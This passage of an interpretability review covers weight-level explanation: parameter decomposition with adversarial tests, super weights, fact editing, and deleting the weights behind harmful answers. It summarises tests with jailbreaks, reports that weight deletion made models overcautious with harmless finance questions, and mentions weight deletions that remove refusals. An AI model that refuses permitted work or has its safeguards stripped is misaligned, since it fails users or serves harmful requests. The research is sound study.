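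In Kundu's largest run, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing 6,144 weights. It multiplied the 1,024 weights of the final normalisation by 0.68, which shrinks all the output scores and makes the model's choice of words more random. This change alone brought the score to 20.9%. Claude also made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely.

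Neither repair appears to have taught the model any mathematics. In Kundu's tests, every MATH-500 answer that the original Qwen model finished was already correct, and neither Astra nor Claude could improve a different small model that rarely got stuck. Two quite different edits stopped most of the repetition, so the success of either one does not show that the weights it changed were the original cause. The normalisation weights together clearly affect how random the output is, but that effect does not explain why training gave any one of them its particular value.

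## Learned components as the rival unit

Parameter decomposition is also an attempt to explain a network's weights without first choosing a behaviour. Its unit is a learned piece of a weight matrix rather than a raw weight, and each piece is usually spread over the whole matrix. Such pieces may be easier to describe than raw weights in dense models, where almost no raw weights pass the single-weight test. The drawback is that a second round of training determines the pieces.

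### How one weight can belong to two pieces

The basic piece is a matrix *uv*ᵀ, the product of a column *u* and a row *v*ᵀ. Given an input *x*, it measures how far *x* points along *v* and writes that amount in the direction *u*. A decomposition expresses a trained matrix *W* as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is the remainder. Besides an exact sum, few pieces in use on any input and the freedom to remove the rest in any combination, Bushnaq and colleagues have a fourth aim, which is that each piece should be as simple as possible.

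Suppose two channels feed two neurons through the matrix [3 1; 0 2], which has a row for each neuron, and every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). Then a good split is

[3 1; 0 2] = [2 2; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first piece has *u* = (2, 1) and *v* = (1, 1). The second has *u* = (1, −1) and *v* = (1, −1). On the input (1, 1), the first piece produces the matrix's whole output, (4, 2). On (1, −1), the second piece produces the whole output, (2, −2).

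The raw weight 3 is therefore 2 from one piece plus 1 from the other. Each piece has a simple rule for when it matters, but the raw weight affects the output on every input, so a rule for when it matters would not be informative. The raw weight 0 is 1 − 1, so both pieces use a connection that looks absent in the raw weights.

The split [3 0; 0 0] + [0 1; 0 2] has the same sum and keeps each raw weight within one piece, but the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) would each need both pieces. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), this would be the better split. So the right decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights.

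Raw weights are a decomposition of this kind, in which each piece has a single nonzero entry. The pieces add up exactly to the model's weights, and none could be simpler. But in a dense model, most inputs probably need a great many of them at once. Raw weights do better in a weight-sparse model, where fewer of them are nonzero. The choice of unit is therefore partly an empirical question about which decomposition best meets the four aims in a given model.

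A matrix can also be split into more pieces than it has rows. In the pentagon arrangement from the toy models, a matrix with two rows stores five features. Two pieces would be enough to build that matrix, but most inputs would need both. With five pieces, each reading one feature and writing that feature's direction, an input with one active feature needs only one piece.

Learned components have another advantage over raw weights in a transformer. Rotating the residual stream also rotates each vector *v* that reads from it, so *v* · *x* stays the same. Learned components therefore avoid the main difficulty with raw weights in dense models, which is that the channels may be arbitrary coordinates.

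### What the training rewards

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this line, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each of its pieces was a list of numbers as long as the network's whole set of weights, so a hundred pieces took as much memory as a hundred copies of the model. The method used gradients to estimate which pieces the network used on a given input. Later in 2025, Chrisman and colleagues' local loss landscape decomposition looked for directions in weight space such that a few of them could account for the gradient on any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, switched to pieces of the form *uv*ᵀ and tested them by weakening them at random. Researchers mostly tried these methods on toy models.

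In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, and left out the embedding.

While the pieces are learning, a second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance *g* at every position in the text. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it doesn't. During testing, each piece is multiplied by

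*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may be absent, present or anything between. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model when an adversary chooses *r* | Make unneeded pieces removable in any combination |
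| Random reconstruction | The same divergence when *r* is random | Keep typical removals harmless |
| Importance | High values of *g* | Use few pieces on each input |
| Frequency | Pieces that the model needs at many positions | Keep each piece simple |
| Remainder | The squared entries of Δ | Make the pieces themselves add up to the weights |

The frequency term is included because one piece can still take part in two unrelated computations. This happened in some decompositions, where the computation depended on whether *v* · *x* was strongly positive or strongly negative. The term adds a penalty of roughly *s* · log₂(1 + *s*) for a piece that the model needs at *s* positions. The penalty is 9,967 for one piece needed at 1,000 positions, but 8,969 in total for two pieces needed at 500 positions each. Splitting a piece therefore lowers the penalty if its two computations occur at different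 positions. The importance term alone gives no incentive to split, because its total would be the same either way.

### Why an adversary chooses what to remove

If two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same score, removing both leaves the score unchanged. A method that only tested removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces together could therefore discard both, even though the model uses them. Removing just one would expose the mistake. This kind of cancellation may have produced Drori's unfaithful circuits.

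Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme way to cheat. For each training text, one could invent a piece that gives the right output on that text and mark it as the only piece needed there, then add a filler piece to make the sum exactly right. This decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs on the training data, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. It fails when unneeded pieces can be switched back on during the test, because they interfere with the piece that gives the right answer.

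Random removals catch some of these faults, but the errors they cause tend to average out. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without an adversary, they could afterwards find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random removals did. The adversary therefore adjusts *r* by gradient ascent to increase the reconstruction error as much as possible, while training adjusts the pieces and their importances to limit that error.

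An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each add noise of 0.01 or −0.01 to a score. With random signs, the noise typically adds up to about 0.3, but an adversary that removed only the negative half would raise the total to 5. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choices across a whole batch of text, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise on one input.

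The adversary makes a large difference in the search for the pieces behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary finds six pieces that raise that probability to 0.895. They form two neat pathways: one carries femaleness forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. But when an adversary chooses what to do with the other pieces, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005.

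A search with an adversary keeps 150 pieces, and even then the adversary can lower the probability to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out much of the model's calculation, including whatever suppresses competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most published searches for circuits. It's hard to say how many of the 150 pieces matter in normal use, because too strict an adversary would also make the search keep more pieces.

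The full decomposition resists a weak adversary much better than a strong one. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats when the adversary takes 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320. Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so removing some supposedly unneeded pieces leaves the model far worse than guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they believe much more robustness is achievable.

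### How much of the model the pieces capture

The method allowed for up to 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. A piece holds 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the live pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The complete description is therefore about as long as the 28 million weights it replaces, but there is less to read at any one position, where the pieces in use hold fewer than 0.8 million numbers.

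Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces switched on, always without the remainder:

| Pieces switched on | Loss (nats) | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
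| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These reconstructions look close to the original when compared by loss, but much worse when compared by the training needed to reach that loss, since the last improvements in loss take most of the training. Removing all the pieces with zero importance also raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do have some effect.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. They used the transcoders to replace all four MLP layers at once. With each method trained in its usual way, the pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or active numbers.

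The comparison partly favoured the pieces, because they are trained to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to imitate individual layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18 nats, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces. However, those transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each one instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. The pieces did about equally well in both settings. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one another, which makes them less reliable as descriptions of the individual layers.

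The test of interpretability was whether a language model could pick out the one example in a set that did not activate the unit. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When only importances above 0.1 were counted, the pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Including smaller importances made the pieces score much worse, but leaving them out barely changed the loss.

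This test checks whether a piece's examples resemble one another, not whether a written description predicts where the piece matters, so it is less demanding than the test Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied to single weights. Some live pieces are clearly mixed. One that contributes to the "her" prediction responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones.

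The pieces do have one clear advantage over transcoder features, in that they rarely split into narrower ones when more are available. Larger transcoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Among per-layer transcoders, 57% of the features in a small one had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the pieces.

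### Mechanisms that cross attention heads

Attention gives the best evidence that useful units can cut across the usual parts of a model. Splitting the query and key matrices into pieces also splits each attention score into a sum over pairs of pieces. Each pair contributes

(*v*_q · *x*) (*u*_qᵀ *R* *u*_k) (*v*_k · *x*′)

Here *x* is the stream at the current position and *x*′ is the stream at the position it may attend to. *R* is the RoPE rotation for the distance between the two positions, and *u*_q and *u*_k are the parts of the two output directions that lie in this head. The weights alone are enough to calculate the middle factor for every distance.

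In layer 1, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that the model needs at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. In several of the layer's six heads, this pair interacts most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on that attention. One pair of pieces can therefore describe a mechanism that a head-by-head account would divide into several. In the raw weights, the same mechanism is spread over as many as 589,824 entries in each of two matrices.

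Another query piece responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because the query piece then pairs with one of two key pieces, one for "it" and the other mainly for "there". In "he was", the query piece responds but has no key piece to pair with. This explains more than a rule for when a weight matters would, because it covers both what the piece detects and why it matters only some of the time. It also accounts for mistakes, since the pair sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

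Explaining these pairs doesn't fully explain the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out how later layers use the information that these attention patterns move. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects them. MLP neurons are the hardest case, because several pieces can feed the same neuron and its nonlinearity combines them.

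### Editing the model's emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. In the outgoing MLP matrix of layer 2, they found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They kept its *v* and replaced its *u* with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face:

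*W*′ = *W* + (*u*_new − *u*)*v*ᵀ

The hand edit made "o" more likely after the eyes of an emoticon. Its side effects were compared with those of LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to a matrix. The LoRA training rewarded the same change and penalised changes to nearby predictions. With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects than the hand edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but a worse one across the rest of the text. With 947 examples, LoRA's trade-off was better in both regions.

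Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that the edit had similarly low side effects to fine-tuning, but acknowledges a gap in performance. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They also used the first editing technique they tried, so better ones may exist.

The edit discards the old *u*, so its success shows that *v* picks out emoticons but not that the piece's original output had any particular effect. Any direction that reliably detected emoticons might have worked as well. A stricter test would be to use the old *u* to predict what the model loses when the piece is removed.

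### The case for each unit

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give two reasons for preferring raw weights. Learned components may be products of the procedure that finds them rather than parts of the model, and an explanation of a raw weight is about a number that someone could find and edit.

The second reason depends on what one wants to change. The emoticon edit alters one piece but can change all 2.4 million weights in the matrix, which is no harder for a computer than changing one weight. But pieces are an awkward unit for predicting what happens when a particular raw weight is deleted. The two MLP matrices in layer 1 have 462 live pieces between them, so a raw weight there is the sum of about 231 contributions on average, plus whatever the unused pieces and the remainder add.

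One argument for using learned components is that raw weights in dense models rarely have short explanations, and mechanisms such as attending to recent tokens involve many matrix entries. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that learned components may correspond to recognisable functions when raw weights don't, and write that their results confirm this for dense models. But they tested no learned components, so their results support only part of that claim. They also hope to use their pipeline on dense models once researchers find a good way to divide up the weights, so they aren't committed to interpreting raw weights in every model.

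One reply to the worry that decomposition invents its pieces is that they add up to the original weights. Any combination of them is therefore a possible set of weights for the same network, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the network with a different kind of function. Requiring an exact sum rules out some inventions, but the filler piece in the lookup-table example shows that the requirement is easy to meet.

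The sum can also be exact even if the live pieces don't account for most of a matrix. The query matrix in layer 1 has only 15 live pieces, so their sum has a rank of at most 15, while a matrix of that size can have a rank of up to 768. Unless training left this matrix with an unusually low rank, much of its content must lie in the unused pieces and the remainder. This split may be correct, because part of a weight's value may do nothing. But one could then explain every live piece and still not know why a given raw weight has the value it does.

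The adversarial tests are a better reply, because they check whether the pieces marked as unneeded are in fact unneeded. How strong this evidence is depends on how strong the adversary is, and the results deteriorate rapidly beyond 20 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only enough robustness for the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. That is sensible for editing, but less reassuring for the larger goal of combining explanations of many separate texts into an account of the whole model. They say they do not know how much robustness that goal would require.

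The network that assigns the importances raises a related doubt. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it uses later tokens as well as earlier ones. Ideally this doesn't matter, because the network can only protect pieces from removal and cannot force any piece to be absent. But if the pieces withstand only a weak adversary, some of the apparent simplicity could come from how the network selects the pieces to protect. Multiplying weights by training tokens also suggests that training this network took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

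Agreement between independent runs would be good evidence that the pieces belong to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model from several random starts and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was 0.48 for *u*, 0.52 for *v* and 0.28 for the whole piece. Before training, the figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. So the runs agree much more than they would by chance, but a typical piece has no close match. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81, and those trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44.

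Bushnaq and colleagues respond that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness probably matters more than agreement between them. That could be true, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same position on a map. But it weakens the claim to have found the model's own parts. Raw weights avoid this problem, since everyone who opens the same model finds the same numbers, even if those numbers depended on arbitrary choices during training.

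A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement raised a different concern. The method looks for pieces that the model needs on few tokens, but the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as a deceptive character's efforts to avoid being caught, might be active on many. One of the team replied that the method had found the previous-token pair, which is active almost everywhere, but conceded that it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all were always in use. The team member said that training should in principle separate two circuits that are both active on many tokens, as long as they are not perfectly correlated, but did not know whether it would in practice. The previous-token example answers only part of the concern. The pair's query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation at longer distances, so a single piece that is nearly always active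 can take part in more than one behaviour.

It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in their announcement that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. But *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) reports that earlier methods succeed only on a four-layer toy model, and that in larger models their pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. Stressing these failures helps the paper's case for its own form of decomposition, but the published success of the adversarial method is indeed on small models.

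A fairer comparison of raw weights and learned components would use the same model and the same test. One could write a short rule for each learned piece, switch the piece on only where the rule holds, and measure recovery as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do for raw weights. One could also decompose a weight-sparse model. If its raw weights are natural units, the learned *u* and *v* should each have very few nonzero entries, and many pieces should be single weights.

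## Deleting and editing chosen weights

Most researchers who delete or edit chosen weights pick them by some measurement, change them and look at the result, without first understanding what the weights do. Some of these changes have dramatic or useful effects, but a successful change is weaker evidence that the researchers understand the weights than it may seem.

### The super weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, identified a single "super weight" in Llama-7B, a dense model with about seven billion weights. When they set it to zero, the model wrote gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 5.4 nats, whereas 0.001 nats was a large effect among the weights that Marin-Llobet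 and Heimersheim sampled.

The super weight's size does not explain this. When Yu and colleagues removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues looked at the matrix that carries an MLP layer's output to the residual stream. Normally, what the layer adds to a channel is the sum of thousands of small contributions from neurons. But if an activation of 50 is multiplied by a weight of 2 (invented figures), that one product can outweigh the rest. They ran the model on one prompt and looked for a layer with a spike both in the neurons' activations and in the channels the layer writes to. The super weight is the one that connects the spiking neuron to the spiking channel. They then set it to zero and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly gone. Most models had at most three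 super weights, and none had more than six.

A single prompt can produce false candidates. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found spikes that appeared on the original demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. A candidate therefore counts only if deleting it breaks the model.

### How it does its damage

Researchers call the spike in the stream a massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced it through several models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers write huge values to a few channels, the stream carries them through most of the model, and late layers cancel them. The spikes occur mainly at delimiters such as full stops and at the first token of a text, almost regardless of what that token is.

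The model normalises the stream before each layer, so a huge value in one channel shrinks all the others. With four channels, for example, (3, −2, 1, 1000) becomes roughly (0.006, −0.004, 0.002, 2). Tokens with massive activations therefore give later layers nearly identical inputs, which in effect act as a constant, and many attention heads attend to these tokens by default.

The massive activation explains only part of the super weight's effect. Deleting the weight reduced the activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, the model regained about 42% of the accuracy it had lost. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places even though perplexity was still above 700. Those two scores could be copying errors. On the other five benchmarks, the model regained about 31%.

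Recovery was only about 10% when measured by loss, as in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's recovery score. Either the restoration was incomplete or the weight also matters at other tokens, since it feeds the same channel at every token.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, got closer to explaining particular weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that channel 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token of a text and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens. They then fed the early MLP layer random numbers. The output had massive activations when they put the largest number in channel 894, but not when they put it in either of two other channels.

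The reason is visible in the weights. If a channel's value *x* is large and positive, the output of a gated MLP layer is approximately

*x*² · Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*u*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

where *g*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are the channel's two weights into neuron *j*, *d*ⱼ is that neuron's list of outgoing weights, and the sum covers only neurons with a positive *g*ⱼ. For channel 894, neuron 1417 dominates the sum almost completely. One can therefore say what its two weights from channel 894 do without choosing a task: when the channel is very high, they make the neuron write a massive activation. This may be the best explanation anyone has of raw weights in a dense model, though it leaves out what they do at ordinary tokens.

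Mao and colleagues found a controlling channel in all six models they examined. They dispute part of Sun and colleagues' earlier account, which treated the layer's nonlinearity as leaving its input almost unchanged. They found this roughly true in only one of the six models. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* offers another description, in which a direction computed from a layer's weights, rather than a single entry, predicts the jump.

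### Indispensable without being informative

Super weights are exceptions partly because there are so few of them. Phi-3-mini has the most of any model, and a method that explained them all would cover six of its 3.8 billion weights.

Massive activations also seem to depend on details of a model's design. Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion weights from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step after each layer cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations don't form if the architecture gives attention explicit learnable biases. So a trained model may collapse without its super weight even though a model with a slightly different design would not have needed one.

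It is unclear how many models have super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions published by Yu and colleagues. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest outgoing MLP weights and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size does not reliably identify them. One of the models that showed no effect was Llama-3.2-1B, where Mao and colleagues found neuron 1417. Searching for activation spikes instead might well give a different result.

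Mixture-of-experts models appear to differ in how much they depend on a few weights or experts. Wesel set candidate weights to zero in four such models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its three super weights lie in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had already identified as critical. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that average accuracy on nine tasks was 58.0% after removing two of the 1,664 experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 66.8% after removing two others from the same layers. Two other models had no such experts.

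Even where a super weight exists, the damage from deleting it is a poor guide to its function, because a model that can no longer use the context would probably predict common tokens whatever the cause. In Llama-7B, deletion made "the" about twice as likely and the comma about ten times as likely, and Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress such common words. In Qwen3-MoE, deletion made the model more likely to end its message, and Wesel concludes that preventing this is one of the weights' roles. Both changes may be symptoms of a general failure.

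A weight's importance also doesn't make it a good place to teach the model something new. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on a four-choice test fell from 61% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this control only once. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the weights trained in the failed runs were presumably large but not super weights.

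Knowing where a super weight is has a practical use, even if we don't know what the weight means. Yu and colleagues compressed models by rounding their numbers coarsely and found that quality dropped less if they kept the super weight, or the activation it produces, at full precision.

### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

A different approach is to begin with a behaviour and search for the weights that support it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this for answers to harmful requests. They score each weight *w* by multiplying it by the slope of the loss *L* on a set of harmful answers:

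score = *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this score. If *w* is 0.02 and the slope is −0.5, the score is −0.01, so deleting the weight should raise the harmful answer's loss by about 0.01, making that answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues select the weights with the most negative scores, then exclude any that rank highly in a similar calculation on ordinary instructions. They tuned the two cut-offs for low harmfulness and high accuracy on factual questions.

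The deleted weights made up about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The models were tested with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals, and their answers were scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Under one jailbreak, which combined translation with role-play instructions, deletion lowered Llama's average score from 0.238 to 0.001. Another jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests being answered. With 256 examples, deletion lowered Llama's score only from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 it did not lower the score at all. The two larger Qwen models resisted that attack much better after deletion.

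Most other abilities changed little. Instruction following suffered most, partly because the models became overcautious, and they also refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Overcaution was not the whole effect, since harmful answers still fell sharply when Orgad and colleagues prevented the models from refusing. Several controls help to show what was specific about the chosen weights:

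| Weights deleted | Effect on harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for harmful answers | Large fall | Mostly small |
| Random, matched for size and location | None | None |
| Next-ranked for harmful answers | Smaller fall | More damage to instruction following in Llama, less damage in Qwen |
| Top-ranked for factual recall | Fall roughly in step with factual accuracy | Factual accuracy falls |

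The last control shows that the method cannot cleanly remove some abilities. Deleting weights chosen from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The separation was clearer in models after safety training than before it. These results are good evidence that harmful answers depend on a small, partly shared set of weights.

Deleting a set of weights doesn't explain any individual weight in it. Orgad and colleagues say that the weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, since a model that kept only those weights would not work at all. The weights are also necessary only in the model as it stands, because fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so the deletion had disrupted a way of producing answers but left much of the underlying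 knowledge in place.

It is also hard to say whether deleting a different set of weights would have worked as well. Orgad and colleagues used two methods of deleting weights to stop a model from refusing, and both had similar effects on behaviour. They report that the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02% in Llama. This suggests that quite different weights can have the same effect, but the figure may be low because one method deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. If they measured overlap as shared weights divided by all the weights in either set, it could not exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, and 0.02% would mean that it contains about half.

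### Does knowing where something is stored help to change it?

The best-known reason for doubt comes from work on editing facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which edits a fact by making a small, structured change to one MLP matrix. They chose the layer with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much the prediction of "Seattle" recovers. Layers where it recovers strongly appear to carry the fact.

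Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at those layers. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J reproduced correctly, then used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood at various layers. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

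One weakness of the main experiment is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer but the last, which left little variation in the scores for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another model and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the model to recall them from noisy input. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at other layers, so the best place to change a fact need not be where the model stores it.

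The experiment undermines the common argument that if changing a part changes a behaviour, the behaviour must be located in that part. It doesn't test whether a description of a weight helps with editing, because it compared whole layers and tracing measures activations, not weights.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided having to guess where information is stored by deciding it in advance. They continued training two language models on text that included personal details of invented people. They split these people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. They then used existing methods to try to make the models forget half of the groups.

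These methods worked well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the supposedly forgotten details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct weights to change, it erased the details much more robustly. Which weights are changed can therefore matter, at least when the goal is to remove information permanently rather than just override it.

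This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because their tests relied on tracing to find where a fact is stored, and tracing may measure something else. LACUNA's locations are also artificial, and ordinary training may spread a fact in ways that no such list of weights could capture. The experiment supports the idea that many parts of a model could store the same fact, since randomly chosen weights were able to store the facts. A list of those weights would help someone erase the facts, but it wouldn't show what any one weight does.

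Other recent work suggests that the answer depends on what one wants to change. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research is about facts, so its patterns may not hold for other kinds of learning. Orgad and colleagues' contrast between harmful answers and factual recall fits this view.

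### Forecasting side effects

Researchers can use the methods above to find which weights to change for a chosen purpose. With a description that holds over all inputs, they could also predict what else will change. Orgad and colleagues learned that their deletions affected answers to questions about personal finance by testing the altered models. Ideally, they could have predicted this from a description of the deleted weights. The same goes for GPT-6 Astra's repairs and the hand edit to a small model's emoticon predictions, neither of which relied on a forecast from descriptions of raw weights.

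Nobody seems to have tested whether descriptions of single weights can predict an edit's side effects on tasks that weren't used to choose the edit. The closest test is one that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran on new text. But that text was of the same kind, the only edit was a deletion, and their rules don't indicate which predictions will become more or less likely.

Such a test would be hard to run on a large dense model. If rules were as rare there as in Pythia-70m, only about 160 to 320 of the weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted from Llama would have a rule. A weight-sparse model would be a better starting point. A researcher could choose weights for their effect on one task, such as closing strings, and use their descriptions to predict how deleting them would change the model's output on other Python code. The predictions should cover which tokens become more likely, where,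 and by how much. The researcher should record them before running the altered model, and count both false alarms and missed effects.

The descriptions would also need to be compared with baselines. One is the score that Orgad and colleagues use, calculated on the same text that the descriptions came from. This score is a linear estimate, so it predicts that deleting a weight and doubling it will change the loss by equal amounts in opposite directions. Testing edits of several sizes would show whether a description captures anything beyond that estimate. Another control is to shuffle the descriptions among weights with similar overall effects. If the shuffled descriptions predict side effects equally well, the originals contain little information specific to their own weights. Finally, the test should include edits to many weights at once, because useful edits often change thousands of weights,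 and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects.
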